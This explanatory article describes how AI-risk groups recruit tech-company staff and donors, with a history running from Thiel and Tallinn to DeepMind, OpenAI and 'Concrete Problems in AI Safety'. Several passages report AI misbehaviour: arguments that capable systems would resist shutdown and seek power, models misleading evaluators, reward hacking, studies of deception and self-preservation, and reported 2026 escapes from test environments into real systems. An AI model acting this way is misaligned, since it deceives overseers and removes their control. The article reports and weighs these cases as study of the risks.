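# How AI-risk organisations recruit researchers and donors inside large technology companies

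## Who approaches technology companies about AI risk, and what they ask for

AI-risk organisations are nonprofits, funders and campaign groups that work to reduce the chance of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2000 they have sought money, recruits and public support from the people who run and staff technology companies. At first they mostly approached founders and executives. Later they turned to researchers and engineers, especially those at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Organisers call much of this outreach field-building, which means enlarging a research field by recruiting, training, connecting and funding people.

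### The argument for AI risk

The worry begins with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways alignment can fail. First, the goal that developers reward may be a poor stand-in for the one they intend. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

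The argument that leads from a harmless error, such as a missed coin, to catastrophe usually relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as avoiding being shut off. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book that predicts disaster, compares such systems to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. On this view, a very capable system would do better at almost any goal if it kept running, gathered resources and stopped people from interfering. It could therefore destroy humanity out of indifference rather than malice. Writers in the field call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

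*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a longer version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in six steps: (1) by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

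Thorstad, a critic, disputes the middle of this chain. He argues that power might well help an agent reach its goals, but that the agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. An agent that wants some power also need not want total power. The argument depends on agents pursuing total power, and in his view neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish that they will. He adds that language models now show a good grasp of moral reasons. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused, though an answer to a hypothetical question is thin evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a real task. The companion website also accepts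 that an AI could in principle care deeply about humans, but the two sides disagree about how likely developers are to end up with such a system.

Experiments have not settled whether people could lose control of AI systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside an artificial test, and all of them used models from mid-2025 or earlier. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still thought that agents could not work alone for long enough to escape control. Part of that assessment was soon out of date. That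 summer, according to PBS, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents are evidence that models can get past restrictions, but much weaker evidence that they would seek power over people.

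People in the field disagree about how AI might cause a disaster. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common account was takeover by a misaligned system. Seven experts accepted it to some degree and two rejected it outright, while some worried more about extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. Surveys of AI researchers in general also find a wide range of opinion. Technology company staff may therefore hear quite different arguments about AI risk from different people.

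### Why company staff matter

Technology company staff have skills that AI-risk organisations lack. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), which examines whether consulting firms could supply more researchers, identifies access to technical talent as the bottleneck for safety work, because few organisations outside the frontier companies and some academic groups can do difficult alignment research quickly.

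Safety researchers inside these companies may also get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than those outside, according to 80,000 Hours in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Korbak, Wang and Balesni go further in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, writing that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". OpenAI had just dismissed all three, which gave them a stake in the claim, but insiders do commonly work with a model before the public can. Pay is another attraction. 80,000 Hours notes that an employee could donate much of it, but also that high pay, in packages that reward staying, keeps some people in their jobs longer than they think right, an effect usually called "golden handcuffs".

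Staff also have a say in what a company builds. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reasons that employers who depend on highly skilled workers are less able to withstand a failure to reach a deal with them. In 2018, Google employees successfully pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) describes that campaign, but also cites some evidence, from outside the academic literature, that staff have since resisted military work less. Brookings, in *Researchers united*, suggests that employees could act together to influence how companies evaluate models and which research gets resources, and considers that they have barely used this power.

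Staff can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave only while talent is scarce. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that this threat weakens as AI takes over more of what junior researchers do. That gives recruiters a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours, in *What should you do next?*, tells frontier company staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon".

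### The organisations

Research institutes such as FAR AI do the work that recruits might join. FAR AI also runs Alignment Workshops where researchers meet. Funders pay for much of the rest. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the largest by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025. Some of its money goes to outreach. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, records open calls in autumn 2026 for training, events and career advice.

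80,000 Hours offers free one-to-one career advice. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others. Training programmes take people who are interested but inexperienced. MATS, for example, pairs them with mentors for a first research project and has supported several hundred people since 2021. In *Building the field of AI safety*, 80,000 Hours presents such programmes, its own advice and student groups as parts of one effort to bring people in. Campaign groups have a different aim. PauseAI, for example, lobbies officials and organises protests to get governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

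These groups are not clearly separate from the companies. Thorstad counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that have put significant resources into studying and reducing existential risk. 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at frontier companies and warns readers against others. One AI-risk organisation may therefore help an engineer get a job that another would like the engineer to leave.

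### From reading to resigning

Requests range from an hour's attention to leaving the company. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding, but the order can differ between people. A rich engineer, for example, may find it easier to make a large donation than to change research topics.

| Request | Main cost to the person | What the person has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Read or listen | An hour or an evening | The subject may be worth the time |
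| Change research topic | Months of work, perhaps some standing among colleagues | The problem is interesting or useful |
| Sign a statement | A name where an employer may see it | The wording is right |
| Give money | The sum itself | The recipient will spend it well |
| Change jobs | Pay, status, sometimes a move abroad | The new work matters and they can do it |
| Resign | Salary, unvested shares, inside access | Leaving does more good than staying |

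A method can succeed with one of these requests and fail with the next because each requires people to accept different things. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, urges readers to choose a problem "whose language already feels like home". A reader can do that out of curiosity, without an opinion on human extinction, but the appeal gives nobody a reason to resign. A stark warning may persuade one engineer to quit and put off a colleague who would happily have changed topic. When the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts about the field's mistakes, they reached no consensus, but common answers included driving people away with weird or extreme views and relying too heavily on theory.

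A petition carries more weight when more people sign it, so its drafters have reason to choose words that many people can accept. The Pacing the Frontier statement, for example, was signed by 394 OpenAI employees in 2026. A research institute with three vacancies needs three people with rare skills, and a thousand mild supporters are of little use to it. The obstacle to recruiting them is often practical. An engineer may find every step of the argument convincing and still stay in their job because of a mortgage or a visa, in which case a grant or a job offer might help more than further reading.

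Resigning can be especially expensive. Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, or become his to keep (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). His departure also served as a public statement, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after it. A quiet move to a safety job would hardly have drawn such attention, even if he had done more useful work there.

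The larger requests can also conflict with one another. An engineer who resigns loses the access that made them valuable to these organisations and the salary that might have paid for donations. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but asks them to leave anyway. He is also recruiting them for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which he says lacks "time, and people like you".

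### How to tell whether outreach worked

Organisers can measure attendance, stated belief, action taken, or counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the outreach. Attendance is the easiest to count but the least informative, since people come to talks to socialise or for the dinner. Stated belief depends on what guests say they think or intend. They may be polite to their hosts, and even sincere plans lapse. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) refers to a similar, well-documented gap in education between what teachers plan to do about AI and what they do in class.

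Action is harder to fake, but selection effects can distort this evidence because people who take part differ from those who do not. Engineers who give up a weekend to hear about AI risk were probably already inclined to take it seriously. Research on the field has the same problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges that everyone approached for an interview already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and that nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several interviewees criticised.

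An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a nonprofit advertises a weekend workshop to 2,000 engineers. Eighty apply for 40 places, which the organisers allocate by lottery, and all 40 winners attend. On the last day, 30 of them fill in a form and 24 of those say they now expect to move into safety work, which the organisers could report as 80 per cent. A year later, 6 of the 40 have moved, or 15 per cent. Among the 1,920 engineers who never applied, 10 have moved, about half of one per cent, so the workshop seems to have multiplied the rate almost thirtyfold. But 4 of the 40 applicants who lost the lottery have also moved, and they are the right comparison because only luck separated them from the winners. The best estimate of the counterfactual effect is therefore two extra moves. Even that is uncertain, because with groups this small a 95 per cent confidence interval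 for the difference in rates runs from about minus 9 to plus 19 percentage points.

Few programmes select participants at random, and nobody can randomise who reads an open letter. Without a comparison group chosen this way, a success story is hard to interpret. One person whom 80,000 Hours advised credits the adviser with an introduction to SaferAI, a nonprofit, that led to a job within weeks. But the vacancy was already public, though the applicant had missed it, and organisations naturally publish testimonials from people they helped. Evaluations of job retraining face a similar problem. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) attributes successful outcomes in a federal programme mostly to wage gains, which may reflect workers recovering from a bad spell, and calls for experiments to find the causal effect. Engineers who seek career advice when they are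 already unhappy at work could likewise see improvements that the advice did not cause.

Even a sound estimate of extra job moves doesn't show what the moves achieve, because a company can replace the people who leave. Brookings expects others to replace those who resign, often with similar ideas. 80,000 Hours gives replacement less weight because it thinks high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so each additional worker means more work done. If that is right, a departure reduces the work a company gets done even after it hires again, but the size of the loss depends on the person and the role, so counting resignations cannot measure it.

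## Winning over founders and executives, 2000 to 2017

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000. Its later director Luke Muehlhauser said in a 2012 Singularity University press release that its purpose was "to investigate the science and ethics of self-improving artificial intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and research fellow there, wrote long online essays about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. The institute reached wealthy technologists through those essays, private meetings and, from 2006, an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. The singularity is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technology starts to change too fast to follow.

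### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was an early patron. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* says that he offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's gifts, and that he joined the institute's advisory board and supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund the next year. The profile is unsigned, which makes it weak support for individual gifts, but its total for his foundation's giving, a little over $1.6 million, agrees with Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a 2006 post on a site about life extension, says that Thiel also gave the institute "cachet" in "monied circles", where people respected his judgement as an investor.

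MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits the institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with founding the conference. But Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute in 2006, told Fight Aging! at the time that the first summit was a Stanford University event organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program. The announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed Thiel and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson as speakers alongside Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In October 2009 the summit drew more than 800 people to New York, according to Forbes (2009), and a weekend ticket cost $498.

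AI risk was only part of the programme. In 2009 Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and giant risks, Thiel spoke about macroeconomics, and other lectures covered longevity, quantum computing and brain emulation. Thiel's interest was probably mixed, since the unsigned profile says he considers the Singularity desirable as well as important.

Thiel presented the institute to other rich people in a similar way. Late in 2010 he invited wealthy guests to an evening on "breakthrough philanthropy", where eight organisations asked for money, including the Singularity Institute and groups that wanted to build cities at sea or slow ageing. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reports his argument that anything truly new "will be seen as weird". According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*,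 Thiel's foundation would match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. With roughly 200 guests, the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching money. Guests could accept Thiel's pitch without believing that AI threatened anyone, because he was asking them to back long shots.

In December 2012 the institute sold the summit and its own name to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Muehlhauser said the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The institute renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and later ran workshops for engineers.

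### Jaan Tallinn, from reader to recruiter

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, wrote the back end of Skype and sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. According to Popular Science, in 2007 he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted the end of human civilisation in under thirty years. Tallinn wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than 1,000 articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them on his phone. Then he emailed Yudkowsky to offer help. They talked for four hours at a Panera Bread near San Francisco airport, and Tallinn then wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

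Accounts differ over what convinced Tallinn. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) reports that he was a sceptic until the meeting, which it dates to March 2009. But in his email he had already called preparing for superhuman AI "one of the top tasks for humanity", so the essays had probably mostly convinced him by then. Few executives would spend a year reading, and Yudkowsky said he very rarely met anyone who understood the ideas and their details as Tallinn did.

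Tallinn wanted to make the argument easier for others to take in. In an interview with Edge, an online magazine, he said he could do little about inequality or global warming, but so few people worked on existential risk that he could make a real difference. He restated the existing arguments in his own words and used his "street credibility" as a Skype founder to get talks and meetings. He also introduced the organisations to one another.

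Tallinn sometimes began by asking a new listener two questions. He asked whether the person had children because some people say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive, and a parent who says so is including their own children. He also asked whether the person could program, because with programmers he could discuss AI as a computer program. With others he fell back on metaphors, which he considered imprecise. He usually told them that humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so people should avoid building something that would put them in the gorillas' position.

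Tallinn also helped start new institutions in more prestigious settings. In 2012 he put almost $200,000 into the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he founded at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Besides AI, the centre studies climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Tallinn told Popular Science that these subjects were "gateway drugs" that would attract people through a familiar threat and then interest them in AI. That may bring in a wider audience, but a scientist who came to work on climate change might reasonably resent being used to promote another cause. Other critics thought the focus on future dangers was wrong. Terah Lyons, then head of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes several institutes Tallinn funds, wanted more attention to present harms such as biased algorithms, though she thought some of that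 work would also help with later dangers.

Tallinn also invested in AI companies, which gave him a reason to be present when founders made decisions. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". One of the companies was DeepMind, whose board he joined.

### How DeepMind's founders met Thiel and Musk

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted to start a company to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything a human brain can. British investors had shown little interest in his earlier games company. He and his co-founder Shane Legg spoke at that year's Singularity Summit.

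In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby said that Hassabis met Thiel at the summit and caught his attention with a remark about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess. Thiel invited him home the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch there. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, credits Yudkowsky with the introduction and quotes Hassabis as saying that he prepared for a year and planned to use Thiel's love of chess. Thiel and his fund invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time.

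The two versions are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction at the summit, and in both the institute supplied the contact. Hassabis used chess to get Thiel's interest, and in neither version did Thiel invest because he feared AI. The summit mainly helped by giving Hassabis, an unfashionable founder, access to one of the few investors who would listen.

Hassabis used the danger of AI to interest Elon Musk, whom he met about two years later at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he planned to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk had not considered this, according to Metz and colleagues, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

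His investment may also have drawn in Google. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says that Musk bragged about DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, possibly prompting Google to buy it. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Hassabis doubted that Musk could supply enough computing power. Google bought it in early 2014 for about $650 million, agreeing to bar military use of DeepMind's technology and to have an independent board oversee any artificial general intelligence. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions.

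### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Tallinn's other new organisation, the Future of Life Institute, aimed to bring AI researchers and their critics together. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the debate had broken down. According to the podcast episode *The Scouts*, outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI risk, while people in the field either ignored the subject or felt threatened. Tegmark arranged a meeting at a hotel in Puerto Rico for the first weekend of January 2015. His invitation asked people where they would rather be on that date.

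The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the guest list and timetable. All three DeepMind founders sat on the scientific organising committee, along with Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, so company researchers helped host the conference. Tallinn, CSER and the institute paid for it. The caption to the group photograph names nearly 80 people, including Musk, Yudkowsky, Google's general counsel Kent Walker and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who left Google for OpenAI at the end of that year.

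The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share another person's talk or remarks without permission. They wanted candid discussion, and the rules allowed employees to express worries about their own company's work without seeing them reported in the press.

The most contentious subject came late in the programme. Saturday covered law, economics and the effect of AI on jobs. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed how and when researchers might build human-level AI, with instructions to leave machine goals and ethics for later. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" began at four o'clock that afternoon, with talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman, after which Legg and Yudkowsky joined a panel. By then the guests had spent two days together, including more than two hours each afternoon on the beach or in informal groups.

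An open letter followed within a week. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Dewey worked. The letter made a mild request for more research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), including DeepMind's three founders and about half a dozen other Google staff. Signatories later numbered more than 5,000, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and included researchers at Facebook.

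These numbers show that many people, including researchers at several large companies, accepted the wording. The numbers are weaker evidence that the meeting changed minds. Hassabis, Norvig and Horvitz all signed, but they had helped to organise the meeting, and the great majority of the 5,000 signatories did not attend it.

On 15 January, four days after CSER's announcement, the Future of Life Institute announced that Musk would give it $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them. Musk had worried about AI since at least his lunch with Hassabis, so the letter probably did not change his mind, but it gave him a respectable reason to act and many researchers who might use the money. Musk did not hire his own team, and the institute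 was to distribute the gift through a worldwide programme of research grants.

Later that year the effective altruism movement held the largest of its three Effective Altruism Global conferences on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. Musk, Russell and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill spoke there. The programme also covered global poverty, so people who had come to hear about charity also heard about AI risk. Many Google engineers worked within walking distance, but the venue is weak evidence of what Google's leaders thought about the subject.

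### Musk's argument with Larry Page

Page, at least, was not persuaded. Metz and colleagues spoke to two people who attended Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015, and they describe an argument there between Musk and Page. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

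Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's whole history to that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived.

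Musk testified under oath, which adds some weight to his account, but he was the plaintiff, and it helped his case to show that he had founded OpenAI out of concern for humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) presents it as his version of events. All these accounts give Page's views second-hand, and they disagree about when the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues say that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page cut him off after he recruited Sutskever to OpenAI, which would place the break some months later and suggest that they fell out over hiring rather than human survival.

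Some such argument probably took place, given the two guests. It is harder to say what it caused. Musk had also lost DeepMind to Google, and Metz and colleagues, like Mallaby, treat that loss as part of his reason for starting a rival. A few weeks after the party he had dinner with Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator, and several researchers. They founded OpenAI as a nonprofit late in 2015.

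The conversation failed as outreach because the two men disagreed about values as well as forecasts. If Musk's account is right, more evidence that machines could replace people would not have persuaded Page, since he didn't think replacement would be a disaster. Tallinn's question about children was meant to counter this response. Musk had been Page's friend for more than ten years and had an investment in the subject, but he seems to have had no better answer than to tell Page he was wrong.

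### A donation and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used Moskovitz and Tuna's money to try to influence OpenAI from within. It recommended a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states the grant's purpose with unusual frankness. Open Philanthropy received no shares and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from whatever the money paid for. OpenAI had asked for funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, studies of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

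Open Philanthropy's reasoning was roughly that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within about 20 years, a few leading companies would matter far more than organisations that only studied risk. Its advisers thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best placed. It thought a funder with close ties to one of them could learn how the field worked, help safety researchers find good jobs and make AI safety more respectable. It judged a small chance of very large influence to be worth the price of the grant. OpenAI also had plenty of other money, so the grant would not leave it dependent on one donor.

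The grant that came with Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board was large by the standards of the field. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, one eighth as much. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the OpenAI grant was larger than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI also gained an endorsement as a safety project from a donor trusted by people who worried about AI. On that view, the grant also gave OpenAI some influence over Open Philanthropy, which would find it awkward to criticise an organisation it had vouched for.

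Personal ties made independent judgement harder still. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Those ties also help explain why the two organisations trusted each other enough to make the arrangement.

The grant page's test for success, whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply, because board members rarely disclose what they argued for in private or what the company would have done otherwise. The public record after 2017 is mixed at best. Musk left in 2018, and the following year OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei and other researchers objected to the commercial direction, failed to persuade the board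 to remove Altman and left. They started Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky's board seat did not keep OpenAI fully nonprofit, though he may have won smaller changes that outsiders did not see.

### Did the outreach speed up the race?

The main objection to these efforts is that they helped create the companies now competing to build the systems AI-risk organisations fear. Much of the history supports this objection. The institute introduced Hassabis to his first major investor, and Hassabis alarmed Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI. Dissatisfied OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI lab began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity.

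Defenders reply that such companies would have been founded anyway, by people who cared less about safety. Good evidence supports the first half of that reply. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognise objects in pictures. They then auctioned themselves, and Google won at $44 million against Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. Baidu and Microsoft saw that AI was valuable without Yudkowsky's influence, and Hassabis had wanted to build it since his teens.

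The institute's introduction may still have brought DeepMind forward by a couple of years, though this is a guess that fits the dates. Mallaby says that in 2010 Hassabis had no plan B, because nobody but Thiel was "crazy enough" to invest. By 2012 large companies were bidding for researchers, and he could presumably have found money elsewhere.

OpenAI is a harder case for the defenders. Musk testified that it would not exist if Page's views had not alarmed him. OpenAI's founders had presented it as the safer alternative to Google, but it put Google under pressure to move faster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried out a competing chatbot, and Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war." AI-risk outreach is less responsible if Musk's stronger motive was rivalry over DeepMind, though outreach had also helped to interest him in DeepMind. The 2017 grant is a weaker example for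 the critics, since OpenAI already existed and had other funders.

The claim that other founders would have been less careful also has some support. DeepMind's founders turned down a better personal offer from Facebook to keep their conditions on military use and oversight. Tallinn considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than its competitors, and told Semafor that the company had held back its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns. But a more careful company is still another competitor. Tallinn recognised this problem when he invested, and described Anthropic as both a welcome safety-focused company and "proliferation".

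The outreach probably had more effect on how early an AI industry formed, and how many serious competitors it had, than on whether one would exist. One reason is that to persuade a founder that AI is dangerous, an organiser has to persuade them that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and an ambitious person who accepts both points may conclude that they should be the one to build it. Metz and colleagues found this belief among DeepMind's founders, who thought their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world.

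Tallinn eventually gave up on steering the industry through its founders. In April 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded would not sign a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause, although Anthropic said it never signs petitions. By then he wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

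## Presenting safety as ordinary machine-learning research, from 2016

By 2016 AI-risk organisations had won over several founders, but many researchers who built AI systems did not want to discuss superintelligence, machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Andrew Ng of Baidu had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the summer of 2016 Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls that researchers often insisted on talking only about short-term issues, then described work on control and transparency that would also matter for more advanced systems.

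One way round this resistance was to leave out superintelligence and offer researchers problems they could start on straight away. Six researchers at Google Brain (Google's deep-learning group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the best-known attempt, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in June 2016.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from the poor design of AI systems. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective, or the right one may cost too much to check often. The system may also do harm because it has learned from too little data, or from the wrong data. An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates five research problems:

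- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Avoiding reward hacking. Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration. While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
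- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that the robot learned in an office prove dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats side effects, such as the unwanted changes a robot makes to a room, as a research problem. Readers could see why each proposed solution fails and look for a better one without having any opinion on human extinction. A designer might penalise the robot by d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the room's present and original states, but the robot would then resist every change, including those made by other people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but standing still can itself do harm, for instance if the robot is holding a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise influence, measured by how precisely the robot's actions control what happens next. On that measure, a button that cuts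 power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested experiments, such as training a speech recogniser whose confidence in its transcriptions stays accurate when there is background noise or the speaker has an unfamiliar accent. Companies that sold speech recognition had reason to want such a system anyway.

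The paper discusses long-term risk only briefly. Its introduction mentions concerns about powerful AI, then argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and that doing so can make the discussion too speculative. A short passage on a "Futurist Community" describes MIRI's work as more philosophical and not much applied to modern systems. The conclusion calls the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

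The authors were nevertheless close to the funders of work on AI risk. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an Open Philanthropy post published on the day of Google's announcement, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the six as "friends and technical advisors" and recommended the paper as a guide to the research he most wanted to fund. According to Open Philanthropy, two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had gone with him in 2013 to discuss strategy with MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, which was distributing Musk's $10 million, supported Paul Christiano with a grant. The paper's acknowledgements disclose the grant and thank Karnofsky for discussions. These ties were public, but Google's announcement did not mention them.

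The framing was sincere. Amodei told Conn's podcast that he found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking, but preferred problems on which he could run tests, fail and try again. He said openly that Bostrom's scenarios were what might happen if a system more powerful than people had the problems in the paper. He hoped work on present systems would "start to shed light on the longer-term issues".

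Amodei thought the paper had been received better than he expected. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term risk, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions", and several people had told Amodei that they wanted to work on the topics. This is an author's impression two months after publication, with no count of how many did so. Praise from people who already worried about AI is weaker evidence of the paper's power to recruit. MIRI called the agenda "very promising". Krakovna (2016), who had commented on the draft, called it a milestone in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*.

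### Bostrom and Soares at Google

Google staff had already heard the argument in a starker form. Bostrom spoke in the company's series of author talks, and the video was released on 22 September 2014, according to the blog post *Nick Bostrom* (2014). Kurzweil, who already knew the subject and by then worked at Google, asked the first question. The publicity for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* included the question of whether artificial agents would "save or destroy us". A fuller version from C2ST, a Chicago group that holds science events, includes the same comparison with gorillas that Tallinn made, and the claim that humanity's one advantage is that it moves first. An engineer who accepted the argument would still have needed suggestions about what to work on.

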